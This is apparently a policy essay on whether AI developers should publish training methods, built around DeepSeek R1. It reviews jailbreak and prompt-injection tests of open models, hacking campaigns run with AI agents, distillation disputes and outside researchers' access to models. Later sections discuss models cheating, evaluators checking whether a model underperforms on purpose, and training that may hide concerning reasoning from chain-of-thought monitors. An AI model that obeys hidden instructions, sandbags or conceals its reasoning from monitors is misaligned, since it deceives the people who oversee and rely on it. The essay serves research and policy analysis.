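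American politicians suspect China of running programmes like this. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) calls the release of open-weight models a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Its report has an annex on the developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. The committee was arguing for an American alternative to these models, but Charles Li of TeamT5, a Taiwanese firm that tracks hackers, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats its models' cyber abilities as strategic assets. A government with this view could stop companies from exporting an ability and still use it itself.

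### Safety tests of R1 and later open models

In early 2025, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania attacked R1 with 50 requests from HarmBench, the set that Marjanović and colleagues also used. R1 blocked none of them, according to *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The sample is small, but a model that blocked even 6% of such requests would have only about a one in twenty chance of blocking none of the 50.

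Cisco's figures show that GPT-4o blocked 14% of the harmful prompts, Google's Gemini 36% and OpenAI's o1-preview 74%. CSIS says that GPT-4o blocked 86% and Gemini 64%, but it seems to have mistaken the proportions of attacks that succeeded for the proportions blocked. R1 was therefore the worst of a group in which several models did badly. The o1-preview result is the most useful comparison because it shows that a reasoning model can refuse harmful prompts much more reliably than R1 did.

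Other early tests found lower rates. Enkrypt AI, a security company, got harmful content in 45% of its tests, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025), which cautioned that US models were susceptible too. Marjanović and colleagues had found a rate of 30% when they asked for harmful content directly. The rates for this one model probably differ because the tests used different requests and attacks.

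The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took up the question in September 2025. Its parent, the government standards agency NIST, published the findings as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), produced for the research organisation FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro. Two months later, CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and, with the British government's AI Security Institute, a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

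| Model and tester | What the test covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| R1-0528, an update of R1 (NIST) | Overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for US models |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (Struppek and colleagues) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism | Low-skill attackers got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time |
| GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 30 malicious cyber requests; 10 tasks in developing software exploits | Refused most of the requests but none of the tasks |
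| Kimi K3 (UK AISI and CAISI) | 41 exploit tasks; 10 attacks on a simulated company network | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting them |

The September 2025 evaluation was politically charged. President Trump's AI plan had ordered it, and the commerce secretary presented it as proof that American AI dominates. But the later FAR.AI result is consistent with it, and suggests that DeepSeek's safeguards were no harder to defeat 16 months after R1 came out.

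The same evaluation also tested whether AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a document. This test bears more directly on carelessness. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow such instructions, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and handed over passwords. Unlike a jailbreak, which serves a user who wants to do harm, this kind of hijacking hurts honest customers, so a careless developer has a commercial reason to prevent it. At least one seems to have done so. No publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's test, though it was less resistant than closed US models to attacks designed for it.

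GLM-5.2 also answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models but many more than US models, so it is hard to attribute DeepSeek's results to open weights alone. Refusal rates are a poor measure of danger. CAISI's biology test scored whether models complied and how detailed their answers were, but not whether the answers were correct. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* describes a similar limit in a test by the security company Mindgard, which got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons but did not establish whether the information they gave would work.

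These refusals do not protect against someone who runs the model privately and removes its safeguards, so CAISI treats its figures as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

### Safety training is harder to copy than reasoning training

DeepSeek published far more about teaching R1 to reason than about teaching it to refuse. Even with the detailed *Nature* version, it did not release the full set of labelled responses used to train its safety reward model. It published its safety evaluation, which rated R1 on its own as only moderately safe, eight months after releasing the weights.

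Even if both had been published in equal detail, the safety training would have been harder to copy than the reasoning training. A team can repeat the reasoning training with any mathematics problems that have known answers, but repeating the safety training requires many thousands of judgements about what counts as safe. The first groups to rebuild DeepSeek's method trained on mathematics and number puzzles, so they copied the easier part. A developer could do the same without being especially careless.

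Developers also publish less about their safety tests than about their models' abilities. Z.ai reported coding results for GLM-5.2 but no results for its safeguards. Colville writes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese companies withhold details of their internal safety tests. He adds that Z.ai built a public list of the software flaws found by its next model, GLM-5.3, then took the list down and said it would report future findings through state databases.

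This secrecy slows work on the few fixes that might still work once a model's weights are public. One is to filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it and a user who removes the refusals gains less. Casper and colleagues report that some projects greatly reduced models' knowledge of dangerous biology this way, but an attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. They find it hard to explain the difference because developers often don't disclose how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it. Filtering is less suitable for cyber abilities, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude that a science of safer open models requires developers to share their methods and evaluations as well as weights.

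### Documented misuse

Hackers have used DeepSeek's models in real attacks. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the best-documented case, in which the China-linked group VAPOR PANDA used a program called ARTEX. ARTEX gives a language model tools such as a command line and divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the group began using it on 17 October 2026, mainly with a DeepSeek model, and targeted more than 200 organisations in under a fortnight. The targets were in at least 14 countries and included American defence, nuclear and semiconductor organisations, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

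CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers were active inside nine organisations, fewer than one in twenty of the targets. A human operator directed the work in Mandarin. ARTEX's documentation suggests that it also works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the group used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify. The case therefore shows that hackers chose DeepSeek and worked fast with it, but not that they depended on it. ARTEX's developer withdrew the program in October because of misuse, but copies continued to circulate, as copies of withdrawn model weights do.

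Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that the firm TeamT5 found state-linked Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine work to AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, but it said DeepSeek's models are popular with hackers in China because they perform well and users can customise them. The increase may also have other causes, such as new orders from the state.

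Keeping models closed hasn't stopped hackers from using them either. NDTV's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Guardrails To Boost Cyberattacks, Says CrowdStrike* describes four groups that used DeepSeek models and various versions of Anthropic's Claude between May and August 2026. They almost always used older versions, invented no new techniques and exploited common weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. They also switched between models to take advantage of differences in safeguards, so an open model may have helped with steps that a closed one refused.

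Reported cases probably understate the misuse of open models, because companies can see how customers use their systems but would find it much harder to see what happens on a private machine. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic's oversight of the system Claude runs on, and adds that such oversight is more difficult with open-weight models. If somebody had asked a privately run copy of R1 the same questions, there would have been no account to ban, and the press would probably not have reported the misuse.

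### How much time defenders have

R1 itself was a weak hacking tool. In CAISI's tests on Cybench, a set of security challenges, R1 scored 16.7%, its May 2025 update scored 35.5% and Moonshot's later Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40.0%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

By the summer of 2026 open models had become more dangerous. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released from January to September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, in which the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks. In the main simulation, which has 32 steps and which UK AISI thinks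 would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier.

UK AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It could be long enough to patch a known flaw, but it is short for an organisation that has neglected its security for years. The estimate is limited because it is based on only a few simulated networks, none of which had active defenders. UK AISI did not predict whether open models would match the large advances that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

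Kimi K3 soon got further than GLM-5.2 in the same simulated attack, reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11. The best US models reached step 28.5. In a separate test of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average.

It did, however, complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. An attacker who could try ten times at those odds would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The simulation did not penalise setting off alarms, though, and failed attempts might do so in a real company.

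Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on advanced Claude models misclassified the work as an attack. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, cited defenders' needs that month when they urged governments not to ban open weights. Some of these companies have a commercial interest in open models, but the Hugging Face case shows that defenders do need them.

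### The biology trial

Biology has no equivalent of a software update, so evidence that AI helps amateurs make a pathogen would weigh heavily against disclosure. The randomised trial *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested 153 novices on laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. One group could use the internet and the other could also use language models. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core series of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

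The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. This is evidence against a very large benefit to novices, but a doubling remains possible. The trial didn't measure how much AI would help a trained biologist, how 2026 models would perform, or whether open models add anything to closed ones.

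### The marginal-risk standard

Defenders of open models reply that their critics often compare them with the wrong thing. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue that what matters is marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. A frightening answer from R1 proves little if the same answer is in a library book. They ask anyone who claims that open models increase a risk to do six things:

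1. Name the threat, including who would attack and how.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Show how much open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied this standard to earlier studies, they found too little evidence to say whether the marginal risk was large or small.

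The VAPOR PANDA case meets the first requirement well but the fourth badly. CrowdStrike identified the attackers, their tools and their targets. To show what DeepSeek added, someone would need to know how many organisations the same group could have attacked by hand or with a closed model. A trial could answer this more directly by giving some participants ordinary tools, some a closed model with its safeguards and some an open model without them, but the biology trial did not include the third group.

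This standard works better for a single decision than for a long series of them. Each developer can truthfully point to an open model that is almost as good as its own, so each release seems to add little. But if ten releases each make an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the one before, together they make it about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰). Asking what decision the whole field should make, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, avoids this problem.

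Özcan and colleagues object to waiting for proof at all, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. They would make each release depend on evidence that developers can manage the risks. That moves the burden of proof to the developer, who might find it just as hard to meet. Their main example also shows that the evidence has to address specific dangerous capabilities, because a model with a better overall score can be much weaker at them. They contrast Anthropic, which warned that its closed model Opus 4 might be dangerous in weapons development, with DeepSeek, which released an R1 update that scored higher on general benchmarks. In CAISI's later tests, Opus 4 solved 66.7% of one set of cyber tasks, while the R1 update solved 36.0%.

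### Harms from methods and harms from weights

In the documented attacks, hackers used models that somebody else had trained. They needed a model they could run or rent, and a description of reinforcement learning would not have helped them. Removing safeguards and escaping a company's monitoring also require weights. The clearest large-scale harm from open models does not involve reasoning methods. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

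A published training method helps a careless company build a strong new system with weak protection against hijacking, and it may help a state build one for attacking other countries. It can also lead to harm through later open models. DeepSeek's paper gave developers of such models a starting point, although nobody has measured how much of the models' hacking ability comes from it. Harm through open models requires a separate decision to release the weights, since a company that trains with a published method can still keep the model on its own servers.

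## How long a training method stays secret without disclosure

Keeping a training method secret holds back other developers and outside safety researchers only until they get it some other way. Shevlane and Dafoe call having the knowledge without disclosure "counterfactual possession", and it affects both the safety benefits of disclosure and the spread of capabilities. DeepSeek's R1 appeared 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview, but what that interval shows about secrecy depends on how DeepSeek got its method.

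### How a secret method gets out

A method can reach other developers by at least five routes:

- Independent discovery: another team finds it through its own research.
- A hint: the announcement of a new system tells rivals that something works and roughly where to look.
- Staff who move: people who know the method take jobs elsewhere.
- Theft: spies or hackers take documents or code.
- Distillation: a rival acquires some of the public model's abilities without learning the method.

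OpenAI gave its rivals a strong hint when it named large-scale reinforcement learning as the source of o1's reasoning. The newsletter article *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* (Interconnects) lists three blog posts, a system card and user documentation, and calls this a substantial amount of information. Three of o1's researchers also discussed the work on a Sequoia Capital podcast, *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Other researchers immediately began collecting clues. *Exploring OpenAI o1 Model Replication* (Hu, 2024) describes an online collection of papers on how to replicate o1, which gained more than 5,000 stars on GitHub in about two months.

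The hint was ambiguous, though. *o1 A Technical Primer* explores four competing hypotheses about how o1 works. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers thought OpenAI had trained the model on step-by-step reasoning written by people, an approach related to a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers. Interconnects at first guessed that OpenAI rewarded each step of the reasoning and had the model search among possible next steps when answering. It reconsidered in *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, which sets out the argument that all the searching happens during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards and tree search and abandoned both, so the hint may have led rivals to waste some time as well as save some.

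Staff probably carry more secrets between American companies than from America to China. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, the host describes a laboratory facing constant attempts to poach its staff. Theft is the hardest route to assess because successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet. Aschenbrenner warned of theft, but American accusations against DeepSeek have mainly concerned distillation.

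### Evidence that DeepSeek found the method itself

DeepSeek already had an important part of the method seven months before o1-preview appeared. In February 2024, its researchers published GRPO, the algorithm they later used for R1, and they had already used it to make a model better at mathematics.

Several companies were also making progress by late November 2024, about ten weeks after o1-preview, when Hu named Moonshot's K0-Math, DeepSeek's R1 Lite and Alibaba's QwQ as models that had drawn attention to replicating o1. But a product that resembles o1 may not work the same way. For example, Jiang reports in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot AI updates Kimi chatbot* that Moonshot advertised its updated chatbot's ability to "think and reflect". That phrase reveals little about how the company trained it.

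Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 is better evidence, because Moonshot published an account of its training on the day R1 came out. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* compares the two recipes. Both companies fine-tuned a model on long chains of thought and then applied reinforcement learning, without tree search, step-by-step rewards or a separate value model. Moonshot also added a second round of reinforcement learning that encouraged shorter responses and cut their average length by about 20% on the AIME and 10% on MATH-500. The two companies could hardly have copied such similar recipes from each other and published them on the same day. The Hong Kong group had probably also started before either paper appeared.

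This is strong evidence that capable teams could find the method without OpenAI's recipe, but weaker evidence that they could have found it as quickly without OpenAI's example. All this work except GRPO became public after o1-preview, when every team knew that reinforcement learning on reasoning could produce a large improvement.

### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

OpenAI suggested another explanation nine days after R1's release, when a spokesperson claimed that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups based in China and was reviewing it.

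Gibney reports that DeepSeek, responding to *Nature*'s referees, denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. It acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which would have included AI-generated text. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

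Interconnects' *RL backlog* gives two reasons to believe the denial. First, OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought and was acting against users who tried to extract it, so DeepSeek would have had to extract it on a large scale without anyone noticing. Second, a model like R1 needs to train on its own attempts, so copying o1's reasoning would have been a harder way to build R1 than following the published recipe. *RL backlog* still considers it very likely that DeepSeek used other OpenAI outputs somewhere in training its recent models. For example, answers from OpenAI's chat models would have been an easy way to start post-training V3.

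Both companies could therefore be partly right. DeepSeek's denial covers only reasoning examples, so it could still have used OpenAI's models for other material, such as writing or factual questions. Even then, DeepSeek could not have learned from those outputs how to reward a model or how many responses to compare. R1-Zero also learned to reason without any fine-tuning on examples. OpenAI's text may have made the base model a better starting point, but independent discovery, helped by a hint, is enough to explain how DeepSeek found the method.

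### The distillation accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models in a letter to a House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies used intermediaries to get around its access restrictions, and that they had moved beyond extracting chains of thought to more elaborate procedures that combine synthetic data, large-scale data cleaning and training on preferences.

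Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot accounted for 3.4 million of the exchanges, according to AI Under Heaven's *Moonshot, Revisited*. Liu (2026) reports in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls, saying that distillation at this scale requires advanced chips. DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's claims at that point.

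The US government then took the companies' side. In September, the National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). They accused six Chinese companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy, and claimed that DeepSeek had used it to train R1 and V3 from late 2024 onward.

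The details the agencies gave do little to explain the original R1. Most of the American models on their list, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, came out after January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough, but o1 isn't on the list. The skills that the agencies say DeepSeek took include legal work, creative writing and answering questions, but not mathematics. The dates are also puzzling, because the agencies put the activity between late 2024 and mid-2025 but list Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic didn't release until September 2025.

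The evidence about Moonshot also conflicts. The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. AI Under Heaven reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Kimi K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. The agencies say Moonshot's extraction campaign began in mid-2025, too late to account for Kimi k1.5.

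China rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The article also mentions a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model. The scale of distillation is easier to establish than its effect, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much it contributes to China's AI sector.

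If the accusations are even roughly correct, a company that sells access to a model can't stop rivals from acquiring some of its abilities just by hiding the training method. Rivals can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, according to Tom's Hardware, and a company can hardly prevent that by policing its own accounts. Outside researchers gain much less from distillation, because imitating a model doesn't reveal how the original was trained.

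### Two readings of the same 130 days

People who favour disclosure can point out that OpenAI's secrecy delayed DeepSeek by four months at most. Three Chinese companies had shown reasoning models after about ten weeks, so the real delay may have been shorter. Meanwhile, outside researchers could not read the full reasoning of any model as capable as o1. On this reading, secrecy did little to slow the spread of capabilities and delayed safety research by four months.

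People who favour secrecy can answer that four months is a long time in this field. UK AISI estimates that defenders have at least four months before open models catch up on cyber tasks. The 130 days are also counted from the announcement of o1, and OpenAI had the method before then. Interconnects estimates that getting the initial data alone took OpenAI about 18 months. If OpenAI had used the model only internally, rivals would have had no hint of the method and might have taken much longer to reproduce it.

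DeepSeek is also an unusually capable rival. Smaller groups could rebuild the method so cheaply in 2025 partly because DeepSeek and Moonshot had published how they did it. If neither had published, DeepSeek would have taken just as long to work out the method, but a less capable company might still have been trying step-by-step rewards a year later.

DeepSeek needed at most 130 days after OpenAI's hint, but that figure is a poor estimate of how long OpenAI could have hidden the method without a public product, or how long weaker developers would have taken without DeepSeek's paper. R1's method was also simple enough to describe in four steps. A method that depended on many small engineering tricks, or on hardware that few companies own, might stay secret longer.

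### A model of waiting times

A small model makes it easier to see how much these dates matter. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose that disclosure produces a safety gain of s for every month that it gives outside researchers the method earlier than they would otherwise have had it. It produces a harm of c for every month that it gives rival developers the method earlier. Without disclosure, researchers would wait Ts months and rivals would wait Tr months. Disclosure is better than silence if

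s × Ts > c × Tr

With s = 3 and c = 2, three cases come out as follows:

| Case | Ts | Tr | Safety gain | Harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and rivals would both get the method after 4 months | 4 | 4 | 12 | 8 | Disclosure wins by 4 |
| Rivals would find it after 2 months, researchers after 12 | 12 | 2 | 36 | 4 | Disclosure wins by 32 |
| The developer would tell researchers privately after 1 month, and rivals would wait 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 | Disclosure loses by 5 |

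When researchers and the rest of the industry both wait four months, the situation resembles what happened with o1, since DeepSeek gave the method to both groups on the same day. Researchers are likely to wait longer than rival companies when those companies rediscover a method and keep it secret too, because the companies have the chips and staff to find it and most outside researchers do not. The private briefing reverses the result because it already gives researchers nearly all the benefit, so publication would add one month of safety research and four months of diffusion.

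If researchers and rivals would have waited equally long for the method, the condition s × T > c × T reduces to s > c, however long T is. With s = 3 and c = 2, disclosure is better by 1 if the secret would have lasted one month and by 12 if it would have lasted twelve. If the values of s and c are swapped, disclosure is worse by the same amounts. Proving that a secret would have escaped soon therefore shows that the decision matters less, but not which decision is right. That also depends on the ratio of the two waits. With s = 3 and c = 2, disclosure is better if rivals would have waited less than one and a half times as long as researchers.

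The model leaves out harm that continues after the secret would have become known anyway. If early publication let a hostile developer do something irreversible, the damage would not stop when the others caught up. Adding a one-off harm K changes the condition to s × Ts > c × Tr + K. In the case where both wait four months, a K of 5 is enough to make the harm of disclosure (13) exceed its benefit (12). K could also include the loss of the leader's lead, if the leader would have spent the extra months on safety work that it now has to skip.

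Constant monthly rates are unrealistic too. The Hong Kong group reported its results within days of R1's release, while some of the most revealing safety work took more than a year. Tr also has a separate value for each rival developer, and a careful estimate would weight each developer by how much harm it might do. Nobody has measured s or c for any real method.

### The unilateralist's curse

Once several developers have the same method, any of them can disclose it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that if each member of a group can act alone, and each acts on its own estimate of the common good, the group will act too often, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

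In their model, publishing has a true value V*, which may be negative. Each of N developers sees that value plus a random error and publishes if the total is positive. Suppose V* is −1, so publishing does harm, and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A developer makes the wrong choice if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability p of about 0.16. The probability that at least one of them publishes is

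P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

This gives a 16% chance that at least one developer publishes if there is only one, about 50% if there are four and 58% if there are five, even though none of them is selfish or biased towards publishing. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner of an auction may have paid too much for the same reason. If publishing is beneficial, the problem disappears, since only one developer needs to be willing to publish.

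Bostrom and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles keeping a training method secret. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed public scrutiny of nuclear policy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb.

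Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could discuss the decision first, although explaining a dangerous method to the others may already disclose it. They could also defer to a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and follow that result. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following February.

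A developer that can't consult anyone can instead raise its standard for publishing. If the true values of possible publications also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best rule for two developers is to publish only when the estimated value is above 0.54. For four developers, the threshold is 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility are less prone to the unilateralist's curse. But to set the threshold, a developer has to guess how many others have the method, which is difficult when its rivals are secretive.

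*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has often done good, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that history doesn't clearly support their principle. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures. They also suggest that scholars used to defer too much to authority, which a tendency towards unilateral action helped to correct, and that modern science may need this correction less because it rewards originality.

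The unilateralist's curse gives only weak grounds for criticizing DeepSeek. Moonshot published its recipe on the same day, so DeepSeek was not alone in choosing to publish. OpenAI's silence isn't clear evidence that it thought publishing would be bad for the world, because it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought.

### Whether "someone else will publish" should count

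In January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot could each have argued that its own paper would make little difference because the other was about to publish a similar one. Each would have been largely right about its own paper, but the two papers together spread the method to everyone. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard this argument and decide as if for the whole field. They also want researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to existing work.

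They exclude only other people's publications, so a developer may still count the chance that a potential attacker will discover the method independently. For OpenAI in September 2024, DeepSeek's own research would count in favour of disclosure, since DeepSeek was going to have the method soon anyway. DeepSeek's later publication, which gave the method to hundreds of weaker teams, would not count.

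The rule is persuasive when developers can influence one another, as they did for a while after GPT-2, but less so when a rival has already decided to publish. In that case, silence barely delays other companies, and it deprives safety researchers of a second account of the method that they could use to check the first.

In the waiting-time model, silence across the whole field would also make both outside researchers and weaker developers wait longer, as they would have if neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had published. Shevlane and Dafoe's rule therefore makes the choice between disclosure and secrecy matter more, but it favours secrecy only if the additional harm from diffusion is greater than the loss to safety research, or if researchers have another way to learn about the method.

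## Whether safety researchers can be informed without informing everyone

In the waiting-time model, telling safety researchers privately about a new training method was enough to make publication the worse choice. Whether a developer can do this in practice depends on what researchers need to know and how much of it would also help a rival. It also depends on whether researchers who have promised to keep a company's secrets can still criticise the company.

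### Using a model and studying it

Employees of an AI company have the weights, the training data and the code. They can use the newest models with few restrictions, and they know which techniques the company uses and what it plans to train next. A company can share any of these with an outsider and hold back the rest. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, received employee-level access to Anthropic's models without becoming an employee, on condition that he kept the company's secrets. He expected this access to let him redo some of his experiments in better and simpler ways.

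In 2026 outside researchers worried mainly about losing access to models. *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from July, warns of a growing gap between the models that AI companies' employees can use and those that outside safety groups can use. Its author guesses that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and expects the lag to matter more as progress speeds up. The post includes a forecast in which the best model of February 2029 makes software research 84 times as fast, while a model three months older makes it nine times as fast. The author thinks these numbers exaggerate the gap, because outsiders will mostly do work that AI speeds up less than software research.

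This argument concerns using a model as a research assistant, where it hardly matters how the developer trained the model. One commenter on the post distinguished this use from studying the model itself, and considered access for both purposes comparably important. Researchers studying a model want to fine-tune it, look at its internal activations and write the beginning of its answers for it. *Structured Access for Third Party Research* also lists fine-tuning and inspecting internals among the ways researchers interact with a model. CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research* found that the interfaces to closed models generally offer very limited fine-tuning and very limited access to internals.

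A company could give safety researchers much better access without publishing its training methods. The commenter conceded that a fine-tuning interface might leak some commercially sensitive information, but expected companies to build safer interfaces anyway because they will want to rely less on trust in their own employees.

### What researchers can't learn from the model

When METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-5, it needed facts from the developer, OpenAI, as well as access to the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. But METR could rely on these findings only if the reasoning and the test scores weren't misleading. It gave OpenAI an "assurance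 checklist" of questions, and the answers increased its confidence.

Access alone doesn't reveal whether the developer rewarded the chain of thought. OpenAI decided against doing so for o1 so that it could monitor the text. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI admitted that they had accidentally exposed models' chains of thought to the reward.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three incidents at Anthropic. The largest was a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. Anthropic disclosed it in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's chains of thought had also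 been exposed to the reward function, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

In the same post, Redwood Research congratulated OpenAI on seemingly having avoided the problem, and noted how willingly OpenAI's models described their intention to misbehave. OpenAI later built a program to search its past training runs for the problem and found that it had made the same mistake with several recent models. Redwood Research's staff, who are specialists and had seen examples of the models' reasoning, had not been able to tell that OpenAI had made the mistake.

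### How much the mistake mattered

OpenAI investigated the damage and showed Redwood Research a draft of its findings before publishing them. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* sets out OpenAI's two main arguments. The first is that the graders, language models that score a model's attempts, gave about the same scores whether or not they could see the chain of thought. The second is that the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, described that test and warned that monitorability may be fragile under different training procedures.

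The reviewer thought this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised about deploying the models. The remaining concern was about effects too narrow for either measurement to detect. For example, if a model occasionally mentioned a wish for power in its chain of thought, and the grader marked it down only then, the model would learn to stop mentioning the wish. The rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer guessed there was about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed concerning statements like this.

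To narrow that guess, an outsider has to know how much training took place. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. The measurements could not exclude the possibility that seeing the chain of thought changed 1% of its scores. The reviewer assumed for illustration that the whole run produced ten trillion tokens, in which case the number of tokens with an altered reward could be as high as

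10,000,000,000,000 × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion

The reviewer thought that even after such a reduction, the remaining training might exceed the total amount in almost any published experiment on how quickly rewards damage monitorability. OpenAI knew the real scale but left it out as commercially sensitive, and even full access to the finished model would not have revealed it. The reviewer called it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's account.

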